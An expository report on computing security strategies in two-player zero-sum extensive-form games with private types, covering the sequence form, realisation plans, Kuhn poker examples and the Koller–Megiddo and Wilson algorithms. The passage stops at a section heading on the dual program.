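# Sequence-form linear programs for extensive-form games, and what private types change

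## What is a security strategy, and why does a table of all strategies grow too large?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses, as in two-handed poker without a house fee. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves, including chance moves such as a shuffle, together with what each player knows when moving. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. For a two-player zero-sum game in which neither player forgets anything, the best play for both sides can be found by solving a linear program no larger than a fixed multiple of the tree. This program uses a description of the game called the sequence form. The older method used a table of every complete plan each player could adopt,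 which becomes unmanageably large for even modest games, especially when the players hold private information.

### The tree and what each player knows

In a small card game, two players each put a dollar in the pot. Player 1 draws a card that only they see, which is High or Low with probability 1/2 each, and then passes or bets another dollar. After a pass, player 1 wins the pot with High and loses it with Low. After a bet, player 2 either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the dollar. If player 2 calls, player 1 again wins with High and loses with Low. The game tree has six endings.

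| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | pass | (no move) | +1 |
| High | bet | fold | +1 |
| High | bet | call | +2 |
| Low | pass | (no move) | −1 |
| Low | bet | fold | +1 |
| Low | bet | call | −2 |

Chance moves at the root of the tree, with probabilities that both players know, and every later branching point belongs to a player. When player 2 faces a bet, the game is at one of two points, one below High and one below Low, and player 2 cannot tell which. The tree alone does not show this, so it is supplemented with information sets, which group points that the player to move cannot tell apart. As von Stengel explains in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (2002), all the points in an information set belong to the same player and offer the same moves, and the player to move knows the set but not the point. Here player 2 has one information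 set with two points in it, while player 1 has two information sets, one for each card. Player 2 would like to fold against High and call against Low, but has to do the same thing, or randomise in the same way, at both points.

Perfect recall matters throughout the rest of this report. A player has perfect recall if all the points in any one of the player's information sets follow the same earlier moves by that player. A bet on High and a bet on Low count as different moves because they belong to different information sets. The condition therefore rules out a player who forgets the card after acting on it, as well as one who forgets the action.

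### Private types as an opening chance move

Player 1's card is an example of a private type, a fact that chance settles at the start and shows to only one player. This is obvious in a card game, because someone shuffles the deck. Treating other private information the same way required an argument, which Harsanyi (1967) gave in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*.

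In one of Harsanyi's examples, two competing firms don't know each other's costs. The price firm 1 should charge depends on its beliefs about firm 2's costs, its beliefs about firm 2's beliefs about firm 1's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this situation with a game that opens with a lottery. The lottery draws a type for each firm, covering its costs, its resources and what it knows about its rival. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the probabilities of the lottery. Both firms now know the rules and are missing only part of the outcome of a past chance move, which information sets can represent. This turns a game of incomplete information into a game of complete but imperfect information.

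The probabilities of this lottery are the common prior, which both players are assumed to know and reason from. The types need not be independent. If two players each draw one card from a pack of three numbered 1, 2 and 3, the six possible deals are equally likely, and a player who holds the 2 concludes that the opponent has the 1 or the 3 with probability 1/2 each. But every such belief must come from conditioning the same distribution on the player's own type. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* separates consistent games, where such a distribution exists, from inconsistent ones, where none does. In a zero-sum game, if player 1 thinks the deck is fair and player 2 thinks somebody stacked it, the payoffs still sum to zero at every ending, but the two players' expected winnings may not.

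### Security strategies and the value

A pure strategy specifies one move for each of a player's information sets. In the High–Low game, player 1 has four pure strategies and player 2 has two. The normal form is the table of player 1's expected payoff, averaged over the card, for every pair of pure strategies.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on both cards | 0 | 1 |
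| Bet on High, pass on Low | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pass on High, bet on Low | −1/2 | 1 |
| Pass on both cards | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, for instance, a call brings +2 half the time and −2 half the time, so the entry is 0. No single plan guarantees player 1 more than 0, since each row contains an entry of 0 or less. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by always calling. Randomising closes the gap between 0 and 1/2.

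A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans; the player draws one plan before the game and follows it. Suppose player 1 bets on both cards with probability 1/3 and bets only on High with probability 2/3. Against a call this earns 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and against a fold it earns 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Player 1 therefore makes a third of a dollar per hand on average, whatever player 2 does. This is a security strategy, which means it maximises the player's worst-case expected payoff. The worst case is taken only over the opponent's strategies. The payoff is still averaged over the cards, so on a particular hand player 1 may bluff with Low and lose two dollars. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, point out the practical advantage that an opponent who learns the strategy's probabilities still cannot lower the player's average payoff.

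If player 2 calls with probability 2/3, the four rows of the table come to 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, so player 1 cannot average more than 1/3 either. What player 1 can guarantee and what player 2 can be sure of not exceeding are the same number, the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens: in the statement that Papadopoulos (2015) gives, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value V and a mixed strategy for each player that secures it. This is the minimax theorem. In symbols, with A for the payoff table, x for player 1's mixed strategy and y for player 2's,

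max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = V.

### The linear program for a payoff table

Finding a security strategy looks at first like a nested problem, a maximum over a minimum. It becomes a linear program because of a simple fact about averages. Once x is fixed, a mixed strategy of player 2 gives an average of the column payoffs, and an average is never smaller than its smallest term. So player 1 only has to guard against player 2's pure plans, of which there are finitely many. Let aᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j, and let v be the amount player 1 wants to guarantee:

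```
maximise    v
subject to  a1j·x1 + a2j·x2 + ... + amj·xm ≥ v   for every column j
            x1 + x2 + ... + xm = 1
            x1, x2, ..., xm ≥ 0
```

In the High–Low game, with the plans numbered from the top of the table, the column where player 2 calls gives the inequality x2/2 − x3/2 ≥ v, and the column where player 2 folds gives x1 + x3 ≥ v. The optimum is x = (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) with v = 1/3.

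Player 2 likewise chooses y to minimise an upper bound u, subject to every row averaging at most u. For any x and v that satisfy player 1's constraints, and any y and u that satisfy player 2's, v ≤ xᵀAy ≤ u, so no guarantee for player 1 can exceed a bound for player 2. The two problems are dual linear programs and both have feasible solutions, so by the duality theorem the best v equals the best u, which is the minimax theorem again. Von Stengel writes that von Neumann and George Dantzig, the inventor of the simplex algorithm for linear programs, noticed this connection in the late 1940s.

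When a game is given as a table, little more is needed than this linear program. But the program has a variable for every complete plan of player 1 and an inequality for every complete plan of player 2, and a game given as a tree can have an enormous number of plans.

### How fast the table grows

If there are n cards instead of two, and player 1 bets or passes after seeing one of them, player 1 has n information sets with two moves each, or 2n moves in all. A complete plan specifies in advance a move for every card, including the ones player 1 will not draw, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ plans.

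| Cards (n) | Moves (2n) | Complete plans (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 13 | 26 | 8,192 |
| 52 | 104 | about 4.5 quadrillion |

The line for 13 cards matches a count in von Stengel's lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, where a simplified poker game has 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies.

Some plans differ only in moves that can never matter, and these plans can be merged. If a player's first move rules out a later decision, the plan need not specify a choice there. But merging does not help with what von Stengel calls parallel information sets, which the player's own earlier moves do not distinguish. These sets arise whenever a player learns something from outside, and the numbers of choices at them multiply. Private types produce them because player 1 sees the card before making any move, so no earlier move can rule out any of the n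 decisions.

The poker game in Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* shows both effects. Each player antes one unit and draws a card from a pack numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 bets one unit or passes, and then player 2 chooses between the same two actions. Two bets or two passes in a row end the play, and the higher card wins. A player who passes after a bet loses the ante. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 decides again. Player 1 therefore has three options for each card (bet, pass and then give up if player 2 bets, or pass and then bet if player 2 bets), which makes 27 plans after merging. Player 2 needs a response to a pass and a response to a bet, which makes four options for each card and 64 plans.

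Kuhn reduced the 27 by 64 table to 8 by 4 using what the paper describes as poker sense. For example, a player facing a bet should never call with a 1 or fold with a 3, and a few similar arguments remove most of the rest. The game's value is −1/18, a slight disadvantage for the player who acts first. But pruning by hand does not scale. With n cards, Koller and Pfeffer count 3ⁿ plans for player 1 and 4ⁿ for player 2. At eight cards, the table has 6,561 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 430 million entries. The game tree has only 505 points, counting the root and the four decision points and five endings below each of the 56 deals.

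### Randomising move by move

Most of this bulk is redundant, and Kuhn's paper contains a hint of why. In the three-card game, player 1 has twelve basic optimal mixed strategies, and all the other optimal ones are averages of these. Kuhn then described the same solutions by the probability of betting at each decision that the pruning had left open. Player 1 has three such probabilities. Described this way, the twelve strategies reduce to seven distinct ones, all on a single line. Player 1 may bet with a 3 in the first round with any probability γ, but must then bet with a 1 in that round with probability γ/3, and with a 2 in the second round with probability γ/3 + 1/3. Player 2 has only one solution, which is to bet with a 1 after a pass a third of the time and call with a 2 a third of the time.

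A behaviour strategy gives a probability distribution over moves at each information set, and the player makes a new random draw on arriving there. Written this way, the security strategy in the High–Low game is to always bet on High and to bet on Low with probability 1/3. In n-card Kuhn poker, each player needs only 2n numbers, one per information set.

Under perfect recall, a player gives up nothing by randomising this way. This follows from Kuhn's theorem (1953), which Foo and Schipper (2025) state as an equivalence: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probabilities. The behaviour strategy plays each move at an information set with a conditional probability. This is the total probability of the plans in the mixture that allow play to reach the set and choose that move, divided by the total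 probability of all the plans that allow play to reach it. Because the match holds against every strategy of the opponent, the worst-case payoff is also the same, and a security strategy in behaviour form guarantees the full value.

The theorem can fail when a player forgets an earlier choice. Suppose a player picks left or right, forgets which, and picks again. A mixed strategy can choose "left, left" half the time and "right, right" half the time, so that the picks always match. No behaviour strategy can reproduce this, because its second pick is independent of the first, so the picks sometimes differ whenever the first pick gives both sides positive probability.

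So with perfect recall it is tempting to take the move probabilities as the variables and optimise over them directly. In the High–Low game this would even work, because each player moves at most once in any play. It fails when a player moves twice. Suppose that player 1 holds the 2 in Kuhn's poker, and that player 2 bets after every pass but answers a bet by calling with the 3 and giving up with the 1. Let a be the probability that player 1 passes at first and b the probability of then answering the bet with a bet. Betting at once earns −1/2 on average, passing and giving up earns −1, and passing and then betting earns 0. Player 1's expected payoff is

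(1 − a)(−1/2) + a(1 − b)(−1) + ab(0) = −1/2 − a/2 + ab.

The term ab is not linear, so a method that climbs by small improvements can get stuck. At a = 0, b = 0 the payoff is −1/2, and no small change to the two numbers raises it, even though a = 1, b = 1 gives 0. Against a single known opponent, one can avoid this by working backwards from the last decision. But a security strategy has to hold up against all opponents at once, which means multiplying the unknown probabilities of both players together. In the example in von Stengel's slides, one ending contributes 10 times a product of four move probabilities, two from each player.

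The table of plans keeps the problem linear but needs exponentially many variables. Behaviour strategies need few variables, but they make the problem nonlinear because they multiply a player's own move probabilities together. There are at most as many of these products as there are nodes in the tree. The sequence form makes each product a variable, and a list of their values is a realisation plan.

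## How does the sequence form describe a randomised strategy?

When player 1 held the 2 in Kuhn's poker, the obstacle was the product ab in the expected payoff −1/2 − a/2 + ab. The sequence form gives each line of play its own variable:

```
x(B)  = 1 − a        bet at once
x(P)  = a            pass
x(PB) = ab           pass, then bet
x(PF) = a(1 − b)     pass, then give up
```

The payoff is now −x(B)/2 − x(PF), which is linear. The variables must also satisfy two linear equations, x(B) + x(P) = 1 and x(PB) + x(PF) = x(P).

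The change of variables also removes the point where no small step could improve the payoff. At a = 0, b = 0, the new variables are x(B) = 1 and zero for the rest. From there player 1 can move a small amount t out of x(B) and into x(P) and x(PB), which raises the payoff from −1/2 to −(1 − t)/2. In the old variables, this small step moves a from 0 to t but b from 0 to 1. The jump in b does not lower the payoff, because b has no effect while a = 0, and it does not appear in the new variables.

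### Sequences and their weights

A sequence lists a player's moves on the path from the root of the tree to some point, leaving out the moves of chance and of the opponent. A player who has not moved yet has the empty sequence, ∅. In the High–Low game, player 1 has five sequences: ∅, bet on High, pass on High, bet on Low and pass on Low.

The construction needs perfect recall here so that all the points in an information set h follow the same sequence of earlier moves by the player, written σₕ. Every nonempty sequence consists of σₕ for exactly one set h, followed by one move c available there, and is written σₕc. A player therefore has one sequence for each move at each information set, plus the empty one. The player who picks left or right, forgets which, and picks again has no single σₕ for the second pick, because one point in that information set follows "left" and the other follows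 "right".

A player can have perfect recall and still know very little about the opponent's move. Ferrando and Kohn (2026), in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, model a batter who chooses whether to swing without seeing which pitch is coming. The batter remembers all earlier pitches and their results, so the points in each of the batter's information sets have the same past moves by the batter and differ only in the current pitch.

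A player has few sequences. In three-card Kuhn poker, each player has four moves for each card, which gives 13 sequences including the empty one. With eight cards, there are still only 33 sequences, but there are thousands of complete plans.

A realisation plan x assigns a weight x(σ) to every sequence σ. For a behaviour strategy, the weight is the product of the player's own move probabilities along the sequence, and the empty sequence gets weight 1. For a mixed strategy, it is the total probability of the complete plans that include every move in the sequence. Player 1's security strategy in the High–Low game bets on both cards with probability 1/3 and bets only on High with probability 2/3, which gives these weights:

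| Sequence | Weight |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 |
| bet on High | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| pass on High | 0 |
| bet on Low | 1/3 |
| pass on Low | 2/3 |

A sequence's weight is the probability that the player would make all the moves in it if chance and the opponent made the moves that allow it. Betting on High has weight 1 even though player 1 draws High only half the time. The weights add up to 3, so they are not a probability distribution over sequences.

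### The constraints

Every realisation plan satisfies the following conditions:

```
x(∅) = 1
sum of x(σₕc) over the moves c at h  =  x(σₕ)    for every information set h
x(σ) ≥ 0                                         for every sequence σ
```

At each information set, the strategy splits the weight of the sequence leading there among the available moves. If two information sets follow the same sequence, the strategy splits the full weight at each of them. In the High–Low game, both of player 1's information sets follow ∅, which has weight 1, so the weights of the two moves at High add up to 1, and so do those at Low.

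In matrix notation, the conditions are Ex = e, x ≥ 0. The matrix E has one column for each sequence, a first row for the empty sequence, and one row for each information set. The row for h has −1 in the column of σₕ and 1 in the column of each sequence that extends σₕ by a move at h. The vector e is (1, 0, …, 0). For player 2, the corresponding conditions on a realisation plan y are Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

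### Why these constraints are enough

A vector x satisfies Ex = e and x ≥ 0 if and only if it is the realisation plan of some mixed strategy. This theorem matters because a linear program can return any x that satisfies the constraints, and each such x needs to correspond to a strategy that a player could use.

One direction is that the realisation plan of every mixed strategy satisfies the equations. A complete deterministic plan gives weight 1 to the sequences whose moves it includes and 0 to all the others. At an information set h, it chooses exactly one move. If σₕ has weight 1, one continuation has weight 1 and the others have 0; if σₕ has weight 0, so do all its continuations. The equation holds in both cases. The realisation plan of a mixed strategy is an average of such vectors, and an average of solutions to a set of linear equations is also a solution.

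For the other direction, start with any x that satisfies the constraints and build a behaviour strategy from it. At each information set h where x(σₕ) > 0, let the player make move c with probability

β(c) = x(σₕc) / x(σₕ).

These numbers are non-negative, and the constraint for h makes them add up to 1. Where x(σₕ) = 0, the player can choose in any way, for instance with equal probabilities.

We show by induction on the length of a sequence that multiplying these probabilities along it gives back x. The empty sequence has weight 1, which is the value of an empty product. Suppose the product of the probabilities along σₕ is x(σₕ), and add a move c.

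- If x(σₕ) > 0, the new product is x(σₕ) × x(σₕc)/x(σₕ) = x(σₕc).
- If x(σₕ) = 0, the new product is 0. The weights of the continuations are non-negative and add up to 0, so x(σₕc) is 0 as well.

Finally, the player can turn this behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy by making all the random draws before the game starts, one for each information set, and recording the results as a complete plan. The probability that the plan includes every move in σ is then the product of the probabilities of those moves, which is x(σ). This step relies on perfect recall, which ensures that no path through the tree passes through the same information set twice. If one did, the player would make a new draw on the second visit under the behaviour strategy, but would repeat the first result under the plan.

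### What a realisation plan leaves out

Different mixed strategies can have the same realisation plan. In the High–Low game, player 1 could toss a coin to choose between "bet on both cards" and "pass on both cards", or between "bet on High, pass on Low" and "pass on High, bet on Low". The two mixtures share no complete plan, but both give weight 1/2 to each of the four non-empty sequences. Both earn 0 on average if player 2 calls and 1/2 if player 2 folds.

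The agreement holds in general, because the players and chance each contribute a separate factor to the probability of reaching a point. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' sequences at the point, and c is the product of the chance probabilities on the path, play reaches it with probability x(σ₁) × y(σ₂) × c. Two mixed strategies with the same x therefore reach every point with the same probability, whatever the opponent does. Conversely, if two mixed strategies give some sequence different weights, play reaches the end of that sequence with different probabilities under the two strategies when the opponent makes all the moves leading towards it. Von Stengel states both directions as one theorem, that mixed strategies are equivalent exactly when their realisation plans are equal.

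Kuhn's theorem then needs no separate proof, because one can take the realisation plan of a mixed strategy and divide to get a behaviour strategy with the same plan. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes software for solving games, also points this out.

Geometrically, a mixed strategy for player 1 in the High–Low game with n cards is a point in a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions. A realisation plan has only one free number between 0 and 1 for each card, the weight of betting on it, so the realisation plans form an n-dimensional cube. The cube still has 2ⁿ corners, one for each complete plan, but only 2n faces. The linear program needs one inequality for each face and no list of corners. In other games the shape is less regular, but von Stengel shows that the corners are still the complete plans that remain after merging, and that the number of faces is at most proportional to the size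 of the tree.

### Getting the moves back

A player can convert a realisation plan into move probabilities using the division in the proof. Suppose player 1 holds the 2 in Kuhn's poker and the plan has x(P) = 3/4 and x(PB) = 1/4. Then player 1 passes with probability 3/4 and, if player 2 then bets, bets in response with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

At an information set of weight zero, the division is 0/0, so the plan does not specify what to do there. For example, one of Kuhn's optimal solutions for player 1 is to bet with the 3 every time. Passing with the 3 and both of its continuations then have weight 0, so the plan does not specify how player 1 would respond to a bet after that pass. Even folding the best card there would leave the guarantee intact, since player 1 never reaches that position.

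Only the player's own moves can make a weight zero. If player 2 never bets after a pass, player 1's decision after a pass and a bet still has whatever weight player 1 gave to passing, and the plan still specifies what to do there. A realisation plan therefore covers everything the opponent might do, including moves a sensible opponent would avoid, but it doesn't specify how to continue after the player makes a move that the plan gives zero weight. A player who wants good instructions there too needs a stricter requirement than a security strategy. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) constrains the same realisation plans to keep the probability of every move above zero, so every weight is positive and the division always works.

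### The payoff matrix and the chance weights

The matrix A has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. Each ending of the game belongs to one row and one column, determined by the moves the two players made on the way. Each entry of A is the sum, over the endings in that row and column, of player 1's payoff multiplied by all the chance probabilities on the path. Several endings share an entry when they differ only in what chance did. If a pair of sequences does not lead to any ending, its entry is 0.

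The expected payoff to player 1 is then xᵀAy, which is the sum over all endings of x(σ₁) × y(σ₂) × c × payoff, where the first three factors multiply to give the probability of the ending. The expected payoff is linear in each of x and y when the other is fixed.

In the High–Low game, betting on Low and getting called costs player 1 two dollars, and chance deals Low with probability 1/2, so the entry in A is −1. If three quarters of the cards were Low, that entry would be −3/2 and the other entries would change too, but E and F would stay the same. A player's constraints contain no chance probabilities and nothing about the opponent. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) makes the same point about this representation. The odds of the deal appear only in A, and private types will also enter the linear program through A.

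Chance need not move first. In an example from *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002), a chance move with probability 1/2 comes after player 1 has moved twice. A payoff of 24 that follows this chance move enters the matrix as 12, while a payoff of 6 on a path without chance moves enters as 6. In the baseball model, a chance move after every pitch determines whether the result is a ball, a strike, an out or a type of hit. Ferrando and Kohn estimated these probabilities from Major League tracking data. The payoff at an ending several pitches in is therefore multiplied by several estimated probabilities, and re-estimating them from another season would change only the payoffs in the matrix.

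*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) treats chance as a third player whose realisation plan is fixed in advance. The product of the chance probabilities leading to an ending is then the weight of chance's sequence. The matrix A includes these weights because nobody has to choose them.

### A worked example

The following game adapts a tree in von Stengel's slides, but chance makes the opening move instead of player 2. With probability 0.4, the game ends at once and player 1 receives 5. It continues in each of three subtrees with probability 0.2.

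In branch 1, player 1 chooses L or R. L ends the game. After R, player 2 chooses p or q, and player 1 then chooses U or V without seeing player 2's choice. In branches 2 and 3, player 1 chooses C or D without knowing which of the two branches the game is in. Branch 2 ends there. In branch 3, player 2 then chooses s or t without seeing player 1's choice.

| Branch | Chance | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff | Chance × payoff |
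|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | L | ∅ | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | RU | p | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | RU | q | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | RV | p | 15 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | RV | q | −5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | C | ∅ | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | D | ∅ | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | C | s | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | C | t | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | D | s | 30 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | D | t | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | ∅ | ∅ | 5 | 2 |

Player 1 has three information sets with two moves each, and so seven sequences: ∅, L, R, C, D, RU and RV. Player 2 has two information sets and five sequences: ∅, p, q, s and t. Player 1's constraints are

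```
         ∅    L    R    C    D   RU   RV
E =  [   1    0    0    0    0    0    0 ]        [ 1 ]
     [  −1    1    1    0    0    0    0 ]    e = [ 0 ]
     [  −1    0    0    1    1    0    0 ]        [ 0 ]
     [   0    0   −1    0    0    1    1 ]        [ 0 ]
```

The last row is the equation x(RU) + x(RV) = x(R), the only one in which an earlier choice by player 1 limits a later one. Player 2 never moves twice in the same play, so both of player 2's information sets follow ∅:

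```
         ∅    p    q    s    t
F =  [   1    0    0    0    0 ]        [ 1 ]
     [  −1    1    1    0    0 ]    f = [ 0 ]
     [  −1    0    0    1    1 ]        [ 0 ]
```

The last column of the table of endings supplies the payoff matrix:

```
          ∅    p    q    s    t
A =  ∅ [  2    0    0    0    0 ]
     L [  1    0    0    0    0 ]
     R [  0    0    0    0    0 ]
     C [  2    0    0    4   10 ]
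     D [  4    0    0    6    3 ]
    RU [  0    2    4    0    0 ]
    RV [  0    3   −1    0    0 ]
```

The row for R contains only zeros because the game never ends right after R. The row is still needed because x(R) links the choice between L and R to the choice between U and V.

To see the matrices at work, let player 1 choose R with probability 3/4 and then U with probability 2/3, and choose C and D with probability 1/2 each. The realisation plan, in the order of the columns of E, is x = (1, 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4). Let player 2 toss a fair coin at each decision, so that y = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The vector Ay lists what each of player 1's sequences contributes per unit of weight, and it comes to (2, 1, 0, 9, 17/2, 3, 1). Multiplying by x gives

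2 + 1/4 + 0 + 9/2 + 17/4 + 3/2 + 1/4 = 12.75.

Calculating from the tree gives the same answer. The expected payoff is 10 on branch 1, 15 on branch 2, 28.75 on branch 3 and 5 on branch 4, so the overall expected payoff is 0.2 × (10 + 15 + 28.75) + 0.4 × 5 = 12.75.

The sequence form does not save space in a game this small. After merging, player 1 has six complete plans (L, RU or RV, combined with C or D) and player 2 has four, so the table of plans has 24 entries, while A has 35. The sequence form saves space in games with more branches, because each further branch like branch 1, with its own information sets, would add four rows and two columns to A but triple the number of rows and double the number of columns in the table of plans.

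### Who found it first

The earliest version of the sequence form appears in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (Romanovsky, 1962), a three-page note from Leningrad State University. English-language papers usually spell the name Romanovskii, and some date the result to 1961, the year the journal received the manuscript. "Complete memory" means perfect recall. According to von Stengel, the note turns the game tree into a matrix game in which each player's vector must satisfy linear constraints, a type of game Abraham Charnes had introduced in 1953, and the result is equivalent to the sequence form. Elena Yanovskaya weakened the perfect-recall assumption in 1970. Researchers writing in English overlooked both papers for decades.

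Reinhard Selten arrived at the same strategy spaces in *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1988). The paper corrects a mistake in Selten's earlier conditions for evolutionary stability, which concerns whether a population playing one strategy can resist a small group playing another. Selten used the linearity for proofs about evolutionarily stable strategies, not for computation.

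Work on computation resumed in 1992 with Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo. They used the constraints on sequences for one player but kept complete plans for the other, so their linear program had few variables and possibly exponentially many inequalities. They showed that a solver could still finish in polynomial time by generating inequalities only as needed. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed the sequence form under that name and used sequences for both players, which made the whole program's size proportional to the tree's. Papers still differ on whom they credit for the representation. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* lists Romanovskii first among its sources for it, while Ferrando and Kohn describe it as von Stengel's.

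## How does a linear program find the security strategy?

Player 1 wants the realisation plan x that earns the most when player 2 replies with the most damaging y:

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy), with Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

As with a payoff table, we can replace the inner minimum with one inequality for each complete plan of player 2. This step leads to the method in *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992).

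### Sequences for one player, complete plans for the other

Once x is fixed, xᵀAy is linear in y, so player 2 can reach its minimum at a corner of the set of realisation plans, and the corners are complete plans. Player 1 therefore maximises a number v on the condition that x earns at least v against each of them. In the worked example with four branches, player 2 has the plans ps, pt, qs and qt:

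```
maximise    v
subject to  2 + x(L) +  6x(C) + 10x(D) + 2x(RU) + 3x(RV) ≥ v    (ps)
            2 + x(L) + 12x(C) +  7x(D) + 2x(RU) + 3x(RV) ≥ v    (pt)
            2 + x(L) +  6x(C) + 10x(D) + 4x(RU) −  x(RV) ≥ v    (qs)
            2 + x(L) + 12x(C) +  7x(D) + 4x(RU) −  x(RV) ≥ v    (qt)
            Ex = e,  x ≥ 0
```

For instance, the coefficient 6 on x(C) in the first line is the sum of 2 from branch 2, where player 2 has no move, and 4 from branch 3 after s.

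In Kuhn's poker with eight cards, this program has only 34 variables (33 sequence weights and v) but 65,536 inequalities. Koller and Megiddo avoided listing them all. An algorithm needs only a subroutine that takes a candidate x and v and either confirms that all the inequalities hold or returns one that fails. This task is called the separation problem, and it can be solved by computing player 2's best response to x, the plan that leaves player 1 with the least. If that plan still leaves player 1 with at least v, every inequality holds; otherwise, the inequality for that plan is violated.

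To find player 2's most damaging plan, we first compute the vector Aᵀx, which gives each of player 2's sequences its contribution to player 1's payoff. We start at the information sets after which player 2 never moves again. At each one, we pick the move with the smallest number and add that number to the entry for the sequence leading there. We then work backwards in the same way until only the empty sequence is left. This procedure also relies on perfect recall, which ensures that only one of player 2's sequences leads to each information set. The same 1992 paper shows that the max-min problem is NP-hard for players with imperfect recall.

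For the plan that earned player 1 12.75 against a player 2 who tossed coins,

Aᵀx = (21/4, 7/4, 7/4, 5, 13/2), in the order ∅, p, q, s, t.

Player 2 is indifferent between p and q but should always choose s, which reduces player 1's payoff to 21/4 + 7/4 + 5 = 12. This x with v = 12.5 therefore violates the inequality for ps.

One way to use the subroutine is to start with a single inequality, solve the small program, compute player 2's best response to the solution, add the inequality that the solution violates, and solve again. The worked example starts from ps and takes three rounds.

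| Inequalities in use | Best x for these inequalities | v | Best response | What x really guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ps | R, V, D | 15 | qt | 8 |
| ps, qt | R, U, and C with probability 1/9 | 13 5/9 | pt | 11 5/9 |
| ps, qt, pt | R, then U with probability 2/3; C with probability 1/3 | 13 | (none better) | 13 |

In each round, v is at least the value of the game, because the program leaves out some of player 2's plans. The last column gives an amount player 1 can secure. When both numbers equal 13, that is the value of the game, and we have found it without writing down the inequality for qs.

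In a large game, though, this loop might add an enormous number of inequalities before it stops. Koller and Megiddo therefore used the ellipsoid method, which has a guaranteed limit on the number of steps. It begins with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every acceptable solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, all the acceptable solutions lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half and tests the new centre. To maximise v, one can repeat the search with higher or lower targets for v.

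The lecture slides *Linear Programming III* show that the ellipsoid method takes at most 2(n + 1) ln(V₀/V) steps for n variables, where V₀ is the volume of the first ellipsoid and V is the volume of the region the method has to find. The number of inequalities does not appear in this formula. Each step needs one violated inequality, which the best-response computation finds in a single pass over the tree, so the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

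The ellipsoid method is still slow, and the slides include the warning "This is a theoretical result. Do not implement." In eight-card Kuhn poker, player 1's 33 weights satisfy 17 equations, which leaves 16 free numbers, or 17 with v. Narrowing down all 17 by one more decimal place means dividing the volume by 10¹⁷, which can take up to about 1,400 steps according to the formula.

### Wilson's algorithm

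The idea of computing plans from the tree when they are needed was twenty years old by then. Wilson (1972), in *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form*, used it for two-player games in general, including those where one player's gain is not the other's loss. Wilson was looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, these are the two players' security strategies.

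Wilson started from the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which searches a payoff table for an equilibrium by changing the players' mixtures one step at a time. For every complete plan, the algorithm keeps a slack, which is the amount by which the plan earns less than the current best payoff. No slack may become negative, because then an unused plan would be better than the ones in use. At each step the algorithm shifts a mixture in a fixed direction until the probability or slack of some plan reaches zero. Checking the slacks directly requires going through the entire table.

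Von Stengel describes how Wilson avoided this. The algorithm first ignores the slacks and changes one player's mixture, say player 2's, as far as the probabilities allow. It then uses the game tree to compute player 1's best response to the new mixture. If this plan earns no more than the plans player 1 is already using, no slack is negative and the algorithm keeps the step. If it earns more, the step was too long, so the algorithm adds the condition for that plan, shortens the step and checks again. The computer stores a plan only after a best-response computation has found it.

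Wilson's description does not guarantee that the number of stored plans stays small. Koller and Megiddo (1996) provided that guarantee in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games*. A small set of realisation weights describes everything an opponent could observe about a mixed strategy, so a mixture of few plans can reproduce those weights. In the High–Low game with 52 different cards, suppose player 1 wants to bet on each card with some chosen probability. Instead of spreading probability over 4.5 quadrillion plans, player 1 can draw one random number between 0 and 1 before the deal and bet on exactly those cards whose betting probability exceeds it. As the number rises from 0 to 1, cards drop out in order of increasing probability, so at most 53 different plans occur.

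Even with this repair, Wilson's method is not guaranteed to finish quickly. Von Stengel notes that the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed games, including zero-sum ones, although this seems atypical. Zero-sum games can now be solved by a more direct method that doesn't require complete plans for either player.

### Replacing the minimum with its dual

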